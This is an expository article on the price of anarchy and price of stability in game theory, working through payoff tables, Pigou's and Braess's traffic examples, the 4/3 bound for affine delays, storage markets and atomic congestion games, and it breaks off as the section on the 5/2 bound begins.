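# The price of anarchy: how much is lost when players choose for themselves and several equilibria are possible

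## Equilibrium, social optimum and the ratios that compare them

In game theory and theoretical computer science, the price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interest. It compares the worst stable outcome of independent choices with the social optimum, the best outcome a planner in full control could arrange. In the usual example, each driver in a city takes the road that is quickest for them, and total driving time can be higher than if somebody had assigned the routes. The price of stability compares the best stable outcome with that same optimum. The two measures can differ widely, and when they do, knowing what every player wants is not enough to predict how well the group will do.

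A game in the technical sense consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. If the players want the number to be small, as with travel time or money spent, it is a cost. Write s for a combination of strategies, one per player, and uᵢ(s) for what player i receives. The combination s is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy alone:

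uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

where s₋ᵢ stands for what all the others are doing. (For costs the inequality points the other way.) The equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises. It is mixed if at least one player chooses by lottery, in which case the players compare expected payoffs. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium once players may randomise, but some have no pure one.

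Nothing in that definition concerns the good of the group. To judge an outcome an analyst has to add an objective, most often the sum of all payoffs (social welfare) or of all costs (social cost). The social optimum is the outcome with the highest welfare or the lowest cost, whether or not it is an equilibrium. For a game G with costs, the two ratios are then

PoA(G) = social cost of the worst equilibrium / social cost of the optimum,

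PoS(G) = social cost of the best equilibrium / social cost of the optimum.

Neither ratio can fall below 1. When outcomes are measured in payoffs, the ratio is the optimum divided by the equilibrium, so 1 still means no loss and larger numbers mean a greater loss. Some authors instead divide the equilibrium by the optimum, which gives values between 0 and 1. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) do this in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, a textbook chapter that set out much of the common vocabulary. They interpret a price of anarchy close to 1 as meaning that selfish behaviour is benign, since even dictatorial control over the players would gain little.

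### Two payoff tables

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating against a defector. Defecting is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, when the game is played once (repetition can change this). The players then get 2 in total, compared with 6 if both cooperated. Since the only equilibrium is both the worst and the best one, the price of anarchy (PoA) and the price of stability (PoS) are both 6/2 = 3.

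Suppose two firms must each adopt a technical standard. Standard A is better than standard B, but neither is useful unless both firms adopt it.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both firms choosing A is an equilibrium and also the optimum, with a total of 10. Both choosing B, with a total of 2, is also an equilibrium, since a firm that moves to A alone drops from 1 to 0. So the price of stability is 1, and the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 10/2 = 5.

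There is a third equilibrium, in which both firms randomise. Suppose the column firm picks A with probability p. The row firm then expects 5p from A and 1 − p from B, and it is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at p = 1/6. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Each firm picks the better standard only one time in six, because a higher probability would lead the other firm to choose A for certain. Each firm expects 5/6, so the total is 5/3 and the price of anarchy over mixed equilibria is 10 ÷ (5/3) = 6. Neither firm gets more than it could have guaranteed itself, since a firm that picks A with probability 1/6 expects 5/6 whatever the other does.

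If a larger number x replaces the 5, the pure ratio becomes x and the mixed ratio becomes x + 1. The price of stability stays at 1.

### Loss from incentives and loss from the choice of equilibrium

The ratios of 3 and 5 come from different problems. Talking beforehand would not help the players in the prisoner's dilemma, because each would still gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of 2 on defecting would be enough. Against a cooperator, defecting would then yield 2 and cooperating 3; against a defector, defecting would yield −1 and cooperating 0. The two firms need no fine, because adopting A is already in each firm's interest if it believes the other will do the same. A credible announcement could be enough to get both to adopt A.

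A little algebra separates these two sources of loss. Multiply and divide by the welfare of the best equilibrium:

optimum / worst equilibrium = (optimum / best equilibrium) × (best equilibrium / worst equilibrium),

or PoA = PoS × spread, where the spread between equilibria is the factor by which the worst one falls short of the best one. The price of stability is the part that remains even when the players settle on the best equilibrium available to them. The spread is the part due to their settling on a worse one. For the prisoner's dilemma the split is 3 = 3 × 1. For the two firms it is 5 = 1 × 5, or 6 = 1 × 6 once they may randomise.

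Both factors can exceed 1 in the same game. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma has a third action, "withdraw". If both withdraw, they get ½ each, and if only one does, both get nothing. Mutual withdrawal is then a second pure equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0, and its total is 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium with a total of 2, and the optimum is still 6, so the pure price of anarchy rises to 6 = 3 × 2. Moving from mutual withdrawal to mutual defection would double the players' total welfare, but only to a third of the optimum.

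Most theorems in the field concern a whole class of games, for instance all road networks in which delay grows in proportion to traffic. The price of anarchy of a class is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of PoA(G) over the games in it, and the price of stability is defined in the same way from PoS(G). The class has to be restricted because both ratios are infinite over all games. As Roughgarden and Tardos observe, the single equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma can be made arbitrarily costly while the optimum stays the same. If the payoff x in the standards game may be any number above 1, the resulting class has an unbounded PoA but a PoS of exactly 1. If x is capped at 5, the pure PoA of the class is 5.

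The product formula holds for each individual game but can fail for a class of games. Suppose a class contains only the prisoner's dilemma and the standards game as first given. Its pure price of anarchy is 5, from the standards game, and its price of stability is 3, from the prisoner's dilemma. Their ratio, 5/3, is not the spread of either game. For a class, the PoS times the largest spread is an upper bound on the PoA, but it can be very loose. In this case the bound is 15, while the PoA is 5.

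### What the ratio depends on

Roughgarden and Tardos list five things an analyst must decide before computing the ratio: how to express the payoffs, which objective to use, what counts as approximately optimal, which notion of equilibrium applies, and which equilibrium to consider if there are several. The first four can change the ratio as much as the choice between the worst and best equilibrium.

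The price of anarchy depends on the planner's objective, even when the players' payoffs stay the same. Suppose the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, which a defector gets against a cooperator, is 8 instead of 4. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 1. A planner who maximises the sum of payoffs now prefers that one player defects and the other cooperates, which is worth 8 + 0, over mutual cooperation, which is worth 3 + 3. The price of anarchy is then 8/2 = 4. A planner who maximises the worst-off player's payoff still prefers mutual cooperation, where that player gets 3 instead of 1, so the price of anarchy is 3.

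Allowing mixed equilibria has already raised the price of anarchy for the two firms from 5 to 6. Two wider notions of equilibrium will matter later. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and privately tells each player its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by switching to one fixed action before learning its part. Every pure equilibrium is also mixed, every mixed one is correlated, and every correlated one is coarse correlated. Because each step enlarges the set or leaves it unchanged, the price of anarchy can never fall and the price of stability can never rise. In the standards game, the price of anarchy stays at 6 under both wider notions. This is because each firm in a coarse correlated equilibrium gets at least what its best fixed action would earn. If the other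 firm picks A a fraction q of the time, that is the larger of 5q and 1 − q, which is never below 5/6.

A scheduling game from the same chapter has both effects at once. There are m identical jobs and m identical machines. Each job chooses a machine, and its cost is the number of jobs on that machine, itself included. In every pure equilibrium each job has its own machine, which is optimal, so the pure price of anarchy is 1. It is also an equilibrium for every job to pick a machine uniformly at random. With three jobs, each then expects to share its machine with 2/3 of another job, for an expected cost of 5/3 against an optimal 1. If the objective is instead the load on the busiest machine, 6 of the 27 equally likely arrangements have a maximum load of 1, 18 have a maximum of 2 and 3 have a maximum of 3, so the expected maximum is 17/9, or about 1.89. Roughgarden and Tardos show that as m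 grows, the first ratio is 2 − 1/m and stays below 2, while the second grows slowly but without limit. When players choose at random, the cost to the worst-off player can mean either the expected largest cost, which is the 17/9 above, or the largest expected cost, which brings the ratio back to 2 − 1/m although collisions happen exactly as often.

The zero point of the payoffs causes more trouble than any of this, because it plays no part in how anyone behaves. Add the same constant k to every entry of a table. Every comparison a player makes comes out as before, so the equilibria are the same, and so is the optimum. But k enters both halves of the fraction. The prisoner's dilemma now has a price of anarchy of (6 + 2k)/(2 + 2k), and the standards game goes the same way:

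| Constant added to every payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Standards, pure | Standards, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.27 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.42 |
| 99 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Subtracting 0.9 from every payoff instead raises the prisoner's dilemma's ratio to 21, and subtracting 1 makes the equilibrium total zero and the ratio infinite. Rewriting payoffs as costs also changes the ratio. Subtracting each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 5 gives costs of 2 each if the players cooperate and 4 each if they defect. Roughgarden and Tardos use these costs for their own prisoner's dilemma and report a ratio of 2, whereas the payoff table gives 3. The difference of 4 between the optimum and equilibrium totals stays the same. A price of stability of 1 or a spread of 1 also stays at 1 whatever the constant, provided the totals remain positive. One can therefore still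 tell that the loss in the first table comes entirely from incentives and the loss in the second entirely from the choice of equilibrium.

Even when costs are in minutes or euros, which have a natural zero, the ratio depends on which costs the modeller includes. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, describe a road network in which all drivers must cross an access segment of fixed length before they choose between two routes. If the part with a choice takes 40 minutes on average in equilibrium and 30 at the optimum, the ratio is 4/3. Including a 20-minute access road lowers it to 60/50, or 1.2, although no driver has changed route and better routing could still save 10 minutes. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, make the same criticism in general terms, noting that adding a positive constant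 to costs raises the optimal cost in the denominator and so lowers the ratio, with no effect on play.

The ratio also depends on the units of payoff, if these can differ between players. Doubling everyone's payoffs leaves it unchanged, but rescaling one player's payoffs can change it, even though every incentive stays the same. If only the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by 4, the total becomes 5 at mutual defection, 15 at mutual cooperation, and 16 where the row player exploits a cooperator. That last outcome is now the optimum, and the price of anarchy rises from 3 to 3.2. In an example from Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, tripling one player's payoffs shifts the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. They propose multiplying the players' payoffs together instead of adding them, because a change in one player's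 units then multiplies the optimum and the equilibrium by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In their example the ratio of products is 9/4 before and after. The product does not by itself solve the zero-point problem, so they measure each payoff as a gain over a baseline outcome in which nobody receives anything. That works where such an outcome exists, as it does when players divide up a resource. In other games the choice of baseline is as arbitrary as the choice of zero was.

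In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) accept the ratio for total driving time, where zero is a meaningful reference point and "4/3 of the optimum" can mean the same thing in two different networks. For payoffs that merely record preferences, they replace it with an additive measure derived from six axioms. They rescale each player's payoffs to have a range of length 1 over the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes (lotteries included) that cannot be made better for one player without making them worse for another. The measure is then the average shortfall per player from the best attainable total. In the prisoner's dilemma, frontier payoffs run from 0 to 4 for each player, so cooperation scores 3/4 per player, defection scores 1/4, and the loss is 1/2. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs or changing their units does not affect this result. In the standards game,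 however, the frontier is a single outcome, both firms on A, so there is no range to divide by, and the definition excludes such cases. The measure is therefore undefined for the simplest game in which the whole loss comes from reaching the wrong equilibrium, and the ratio, despite its faults, is still the available measure for that purpose.

### Where the idea came from

Long before anyone measured the loss, game theorists knew informally that self-interest can leave everybody worse off. *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey 1983, a working paper published as a journal article in 1986) proved a theorem about when this happens in games with smooth payoff functions. An outcome is efficient in this sense if no other outcome is at least as good for all players and better for some. Setting aside exceptional cases that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs would remove, an equilibrium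 can be efficient only if at least one player's strategy is at a corner of the set of available strategies. The proof counts equations. Away from the corners, the equilibrium conditions already supply as many equations as there are unknowns. Efficiency adds one more, and a system with more equations than unknowns almost never has a solution. If the strategies are lotteries over a finite list of actions, the corners are the pure strategies, which is why the equilibrium where the two firms both choose A can be efficient. The theorem does not measure how large the loss is.

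The price of anarchy came from computer science. In 1999 Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied, in *Worst-case Equilibria*, how much performance a network loses when internet users send traffic over parallel links with no authority to direct them. With two identical links, the loss is at most a factor of 3/2. They called the worst equilibrium cost divided by the optimal cost the "coordination ratio". Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou thought this implicitly assumed some coordination, and they wanted to measure the loss from having none.

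The coordination ratio is modelled on two ratios that computer scientists already used. Many optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly in reasonable time, and an approximation ratio bounds how far a fast method's answer can be from the best one. An online algorithm has to act before it has seen all of its input, and its competitive ratio bounds the loss compared with an algorithm that had the whole input from the start. The first ratio measures the loss from limited computing power, the second the loss from missing information, and the coordination ratio the loss from a lack of coordination. The practice of dividing by the optimum rather than subtracting also comes from these earlier ratios. The analogy is imperfect in one respect, since a programmer chooses which algorithm to run but nobody chooses which equilibrium the players will reach, which is a reason to want a guarantee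 that covers every equilibrium.

Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used it in the abstract of the 2009 journal version of their paper. Schulz and Stier Moses studied the corresponding ratio for the best equilibrium in 2003, and some authors called it the "optimistic price of anarchy". Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) gave it its lasting name, the "price of stability", in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. They argued that network users are rarely left entirely to themselves, because a protocol in effect proposes a solution that each user can accept or abandon. The best equilibrium is the best proposal that no user will want to abandon, and the price of stability measures how much worse it is than the social optimum. This is also why researchers usually compute the price of stability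 for pure equilibria only. A mixed equilibrium may randomise over combinations that are not themselves equilibria, and it is hard to see how a designer could propose that as a single plan.

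## Traffic made of many small drivers

When a road network has so many drivers that no single one affects congestion, all its equilibria have the same total travel time. The price of anarchy then equals the price of stability, and the whole loss comes from drivers' incentives. The maximum loss is known and depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic, but hardly at all on the layout of the roads.

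### Flows, delays and Wardrop's condition

The model has junctions, one-way roads between them, and a given amount of traffic for each pair of origin and destination. A flow f divides this traffic among the available routes. Write fₑ for the resulting traffic on road e, and cₑ(x) for the time it takes to drive along e when it carries traffic x. This delay varies continuously with traffic and never falls as traffic rises. The social cost is the total travel time,

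C(f) = Σₑ fₑ · cₑ(fₑ).

Game theorists call the model nonatomic because each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect any delay by changing route. A Nash equilibrium is then equivalent to a condition that the traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop published in 1952: all routes in use between an origin and a destination take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) traces the idea back to Kohl in 1841 and Knight in 1924, but it is usually called Wardrop equilibrium. Wardrop also stated the planner's alternative of minimizing the average journey time.

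### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. One unit of traffic has to get from one town to another. A wide road always takes an hour. A narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it, so it is quicker than the wide road unless every driver takes it. In equilibrium, everybody takes the narrow road and spends an hour on it.

A planner who sends a share x of drivers along the narrow road gets an average time of x · x + (1 − x) · 1 hours. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Compared with the equilibrium, half of the drivers save 30 minutes and the other half lose nothing. But this split does not last, because each driver on the wide road could cut the trip from 60 minutes to 30 by switching.

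Too many drivers take the narrow road because each bears only half the travel time they add. An extra driver there spends x hours and also slows down the x drivers already on the road, which adds another x hours in total. The full increase is 2x, and a planner stops adding drivers when 2x reaches the 1 hour of the wide road. For a general delay function c, an extra driver adds c(x) + x · c′(x) to total travel time, and drivers ignore the second term. A toll equal to that term would correct their choice, as a later section explains.

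Ignoring that term is sometimes harmless. If every delay is proportional to traffic, c(x) = ax, drivers bear half of the full cost on every road. They therefore rank routes as the planner would, and Roughgarden and Tardos note in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that the equilibrium is optimal. Pigou's drivers choose inefficiently because they bear half of the full cost on one road and all of it on the other.

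### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make everybody's journey longer. His German paper appeared in English as Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In a common version of the paradox, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads Start–A and B–End are narrow and take T/100 minutes when T drivers use them. The roads Start–B and A–End take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. In equilibrium 2,000 drivers take each route, and every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

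Now somebody builds a link from A to B that takes almost no time. Start–A takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so the quickest way to reach B is now through A. For the same reason, the quickest way from A to End is now through B. All 4,000 drivers take Start–A–B–End and need 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85. Everyone would save 15 minutes if nobody used the link, but then the first driver to use it would get through in about 40 minutes.

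A planner would send 500 drivers across the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes, for an average time of 64.7 minutes. The new road therefore lowers the optimal average time by about 20 seconds but raises the equilibrium time by 15 minutes, and the price of anarchy goes from 1 to 1.24. If the fixed stretches took 40 minutes instead of 45, the equilibrium time would go from 60 to 80, a factor of 4/3. The web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks* describes the phenomenon as counterintuitive but not a real paradox, since an equilibrium is not the same as an optimum. That seems right, because adding an option can worsen the equilibrium even though it never worsens the optimum.

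*Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) surveys how much closing roads can reduce travel time. If all traffic shares one origin and one destination, closing k roads can cut travel time by a factor of at most k + 1, and suitably steep delay functions attain that factor. With two origin–destination pairs, the possible factor grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even when delays are straight-line functions of traffic, no efficient algorithm for choosing which roads to close can guarantee a travel time within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best achievable by closing roads, unless P = NP, and leaving every road open already guarantees a factor of 4/3.

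### Why all equilibria cost the same

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed in 1956 that the equilibria of a road network are exactly the flows that minimise a single quantity,

Φ(f) = Σₑ ∫₀^fₑ cₑ(t) dt.

This is a potential function. Moving a small amount of traffic from one route to another changes Φ by that amount times the difference between the two travel times, so at a minimum of Φ no driver has a quicker route. Because delays never fall as traffic rises, Φ is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom), so any traffic pattern in which no driver has a quicker route is also a minimum of Φ.

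Suppose two different flows both minimise Φ. By convexity, every mixture of them does too, which is possible only if each road's delay stays constant between its two traffic levels. Each road therefore takes equally long in both flows, as does each trip, so the total travel time is the same. For example, if two identical roads always take an hour, any split of the traffic between them is an equilibrium with the same total travel time.

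So the spread between equilibria is 1 in every such network, and PoA = PoS. Unlike the two firms choosing a standard, Pigou's drivers would gain nothing from an announcement, because no equilibrium is better than the one they already reach.

This depends on roads that can always take one more car. Correa and colleagues found that when roads have hard capacity limits, average travel times can differ greatly between equilibria. In one example, one unit of traffic crosses Braess's network, with narrow roads that take time x, fixed roads that take 1 and a link that takes 0. Each narrow road can carry at most half a unit, and an added direct road from Start to End always takes 29. If half the traffic uses the link, it fills both narrow roads, and the other half has to take the direct road because every quicker route uses one of them. This is an equilibrium with an average time of (1 + 29)/2 =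 15. If instead half the traffic goes through A and half through B, without using the link, everyone needs 1.5. That is also an equilibrium, and it is the optimum, so the price of stability is 1. The average time in the bad equilibrium is ten times the optimum, and this ratio grows without limit as the direct road gets longer. In the same paper, they prove that the best equilibrium of a network with capacity limits always satisfies the bounds that hold for networks without them.

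### The 4/3 bound

Suppose every delay is affine, with a fixed part plus a part proportional to traffic: cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ, where neither coefficient is negative. On each road, the integral in the potential function Φ is between half and all of that road's total delay, so a flow that minimises Φ has a total delay at most twice the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos lowered this factor from 2 to 4/3, which Pigou's example attains. Their proof is fairly long. The proof below, found by Correa and colleagues, is much shorter.

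Let f be an equilibrium and g any other flow that carries the same trips.

**Step 1.** Freeze the delay on every road at its equilibrium value cₑ(fₑ). At these frozen delays all traffic in f is already on a quickest route, so sending it along the routes of g instead cannot save time:

Σₑ fₑ · cₑ(fₑ) ≤ Σₑ gₑ · cₑ(fₑ).

This is the variational inequality, which Smith introduced for traffic in 1979. The left side is C(f). The right side combines the traffic of g with the delays of f, so it is not C(g).

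**Step 2.** Write out the right side with affine delays. It is the sum of aₑfₑgₑ + bₑgₑ over all roads. For any two numbers x and y,

xy ≤ x²/4 + y²,

because (x/2 − y)² cannot be negative. Put x = fₑ and y = gₑ. The right side is then at most

Σₑ (aₑgₑ² + bₑgₑ) + ¼ Σₑ aₑfₑ².

The first sum is exactly C(g). The second is at most C(f), since C(f) contains the same terms aₑfₑ² plus the fixed delays.

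**Step 3.** Together these give C(f) ≤ C(g) + ¼C(f), so ¾C(f) ≤ C(g). Taking g to be the optimum gives C(f) ≤ 4/3 · C(g).

In Pigou's example, every step of the argument holds with equality. The narrow road carries 1 in equilibrium and 1/2 at the optimum, so x/2 − y = 0, and nobody in equilibrium spends any time on a fixed delay. Most networks do better because they have fixed delays, which the second step ignores. If congestion accounts for only a share s of all travel time in equilibrium, the same argument gives a ratio of at most 4/(4 − s). For example, if half of the travel time in equilibrium is what the same trips would take on empty roads, the total is at most 8/7 of the optimum, or about 14 per cent above it.

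The theorem also limits Braess's paradox. Any routes drivers take after some roads close were also available before, so the total travel time cannot fall below the optimum for the full network. With affine delays and a single origin and destination, closing roads therefore shortens the trip by at most a quarter. Roughgarden and Tardos apply this to a device that Cohen and Horowitz built from strings and springs, in which cutting one taut string makes a hanging weight rise. Forces correspond to traffic and lengths to delays, so no set of cuts can raise the weight by more than a quarter of its original distance from the support.

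### Why two roads are already the worst case

Roughgarden (2002) proved in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that the worst-case price of anarchy is no higher in a large network with many crossing streams of traffic than on two parallel roads.

Start with two roads and traffic r. One road has some delay function c, and the other always takes c(r), which is as long as the first road takes when it carries everybody. As in Pigou's example, it is an equilibrium for all traffic to use the first road, at a total cost of r · c(r). A planner can leave x on it and move the rest. The largest ratio obtainable in this way from a class of delay functions is the Pigou bound of the class:

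α = the supremum, over all c in the class and all x and r, of r · c(r) / [x · c(x) + (r − x) · c(r)].

The price of anarchy of the class is at least α if the class includes constant delays, since these two-road networks then belong to it. To see that it is no more than α in any network, take an equilibrium f and an optimum g, and apply the definition to each road separately with r = fₑ and x = gₑ. Rearranged, it reads

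gₑ · cₑ(gₑ) ≥ fₑ · cₑ(fₑ)/α + (gₑ − fₑ) · cₑ(fₑ).

Summing over all roads turns the left side into C(g) and the first term on the right into C(f)/α. The remaining terms add up to at least zero, again by the variational inequality, so C(f) ≤ α · C(g).

The bound doesn't depend on the shape of the network, because the argument compares each road with itself and the only fact it uses about the whole network is the variational inequality, which holds on any network. If a class has no constant delays but includes some road that takes time even when empty, the worst case may need many parallel roads or paths instead of two. If every road in the class takes no time when empty, the Pigou bound α is still an upper limit but may be too high. For example, delays of the form ax have a Pigou bound of 4/3 and a true ratio of 1. Roughgarden also warns that the result fails for related models, including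 those in which single drivers control a noticeable share of the traffic.

For practical purposes, the theorem turns a search through all networks into a calculus exercise. Let the delays be polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients. The worst case is Pigou's network with xᵈ in place of x. All traffic on that road costs 1. The planner minimises xᵈ⁺¹ + 1 − x, which gives x = (d + 1)^(−1/d), and the price of anarchy is

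[1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)]^(−1).

| Degree d | Share the planner leaves on the congestible road | Planner's average time | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.3 |

Degree 4 matters most for roads because transport engineers often model delay with polynomials of that degree. As d grows, the ratio grows without limit, roughly like d/log d. In the last row, the ratio is large because moving fewer than one driver in twenty to the slow road would let the rest travel almost without delay, but no driver has a reason to move.

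Delays on computer networks often follow the queueing formula 1/(u − x), where u is a link's capacity and x is its traffic. They rise sharply as traffic nears capacity, so the price of anarchy depends on how full the links can get. If R is the total traffic in the network and u is the capacity of the smallest link, with R below u, Roughgarden finds a price of anarchy of ½(1 + √(u/(u − R))). That is 1.21 when R is half of u, 2.08 at 90 per cent and 5.5 at 99 per cent.

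### Optimal routing of twice the traffic

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for all delay functions, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most that of the best possible routing of twice as much traffic on the same roads. If both routings carry the same amount of traffic, no finite bound on the ratio of their total travel times holds for all delay functions.

Let f be an equilibrium with total delay C(f), and let g carry twice as much traffic between every origin and destination. Suppose that no road's delay could fall below its equilibrium value cₑ(fₑ), even if the road were empty. Every trip in g would then take at least as long as a trip between the same two points in f, and g has twice as many trips, so its total delay would be at least 2C(f). This assumption raises delays only on roads where g has less traffic than f. On each of these roads, it adds at most cₑ(fₑ) for each of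 fewer than fₑ drivers, which is at most the road's total delay in f. Summed over all roads, the assumption adds at most C(f), so the true total delay of g is at least 2C(f) − C(f) = C(f).

The same reasoning works for smaller increases. If the planner has to route 1 + γ times the traffic, the equilibrium costs at most 1/γ times as much as the planner's solution. For γ = 0.1 this is a factor of 10, which is a weak bound.

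The theorem also implies that if every delay c(x) is improved to c(x/2)/2, drivers who choose for themselves do at least as well as drivers under optimal control on the old network. For the queueing formula, this improvement is the same as doubling every link's capacity, and Roughgarden recommends it for networks where capacity is cheap. The result is less useful for roads, because c(x/2)/2 also halves the travel time on an empty road. Doubling the number of lanes gives at best c(x/2), so cars would also have to drive twice as fast.

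### The same 4/3 in electricity storage

A battery operator buys electricity when demand is low and sells it when demand is high, which lowers the cost of generation because the most expensive power stations run less. Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis (2026), in *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage*, compare an operator who maximises profit with a planner who uses the same battery to minimise generation cost. When the price of electricity rises linearly with demand, the planner saves at most 4/3 times as much as the operator, and no smaller bound holds.

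In the simplest case, the battery offsets a fraction k of the swings in demand around its average. The extra cost of uneven demand is proportional to the square of the remaining swing, so the battery saves a fraction 1 − (1 − k)² of that cost. The planner chooses k = 1, which flattens demand completely. But the price is then flat too, so the operator would earn nothing from buying and selling. The operator's profit is proportional to k(1 − k), the amount traded times the remaining difference in price. It is largest at k = 1/2, where the saving is 3/4 of the planner's.

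Jiang and colleagues prove that 4/3 remains the limit when demand is random and the battery has restrictions on its power, its capacity or the speed at which it can change output. Like the proof for roads, theirs starts with a variational inequality for the operator's best plan and then uses the fact that a square cannot be negative. Costs are quadratic in both settings, but Pigou's drivers use the narrow road twice as much as they should because they ignore the delay they cause, while the operator uses the battery half as much as it should because trading more would move the price against it.

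However, the storage ratio compares savings, while the traffic ratio compares total costs. In one example from the paper, generation costs 1.5 without a battery, 1 when the planner runs the battery and 1.125 when the operator does. The ratio of the savings, 0.5 to 0.375, is 4/3, but the ratio of the total costs is only 1.125. The resemblance also weakens when the curves are not straight lines. If price is a power of demand and demand has just two levels, the storage ratio never exceeds 2 as the power rises, whereas the traffic ratio grows without limit. Other convex price curves can make the storage loss arbitrarily large.

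Batteries and traffic differ most clearly when there are more players. With n identical batteries competing under linear prices, the equilibrium is again unique, so PoA = PoS, and the ratio is (n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)). It falls from 4/3 with one operator to 9/8 with two and 121/120 with ten. In traffic, the worst ratio is 4/3 even with infinitely many drivers. They differ because the price of electricity in this model equals the cost of generating one more unit, so an operator too small to move the price has the right incentive. A driver too small to affect congestion responds to the delay on the road, which leaves out the time everyone else loses.

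## Congestion and load balancing with a finite number of players

With only two drivers, Pigou's roads have equilibria with different total travel times. The wide road takes an hour, and the narrow road takes half an hour for one driver and an hour for two. If both drivers take the narrow road, each spends an hour, and neither would save time by switching. If they split up, one spends 30 minutes and the other 60, and the slower driver gains nothing by switching because the narrow road would then take an hour too. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the split is also optimal. The price of anarchy is 120/90 = 4/3, the same as with infinitely many drivers, but here nothing is lost if the drivers reach the better equilibrium.

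Suppose there are n drivers and the narrow road takes k/n hours when k of them use it. In equilibrium, either all n drivers or all but one use it. The price of anarchy is 4/3 for every even n in the table, but its two factors change with n.

| Drivers | Average minutes, worst equilibrium | Average minutes, best equilibrium | Average minutes, optimum | PoS | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 1 | 1.33 |
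| 4 | 60 | 48.75 | 45 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 60 | 54.6 | 45 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 60 | 59.4 | 45 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Infinitely many | 60 | 60 | 45 | 1.33 | 1 |

The better equilibrium exists because the one driver on the wide road considers how much switching would slow the narrow road. In this example, that effect fades as the number of drivers grows. In other games with few players, it can make the total delay in the worst equilibrium much more than 4/3 of the optimum.

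### Atomic congestion games

An atomic congestion game has n players and a set of resources, such as roads, network links or machines. Each player chooses one set of resources from those open to it, which on a road network means one route, and cannot divide itself between several. If k players use resource e, each of them pays cₑ(k), and a player's cost is the sum over the resources it uses. With nₑ for the number of users of e, the social cost is

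C = Σₑ nₑ · cₑ(nₑ).

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that they always have a pure equilibrium. The proof uses a potential function,

Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ)].

When a player leaves a resource with k users, Φ falls by cₑ(k), the player's cost there. When a player joins a resource that already has k users, Φ rises by cₑ(k + 1), the player's new cost there. Every move therefore changes Φ by the change in the mover's cost, and an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no single player's move lowers Φ. With infinitely many drivers, the potential was bowl-shaped, so all equilibria had the same cost. With finitely many players, each move shifts a whole player, and Φ can have several low points where no single player's move lowers it further.

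### The 5/2 bound and games that attain it

If every cost is affine, cₑ(k) = aₑk + bₑ, with nonnegative coefficients, the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 2 for two players and 5/2 for three or more. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved the bound of 5/2 in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (2005), and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved it independently the same year in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*. The next section gives the proof, which adds up the players' equilibrium conditions. Small examples show that the bounds cannot be lower.

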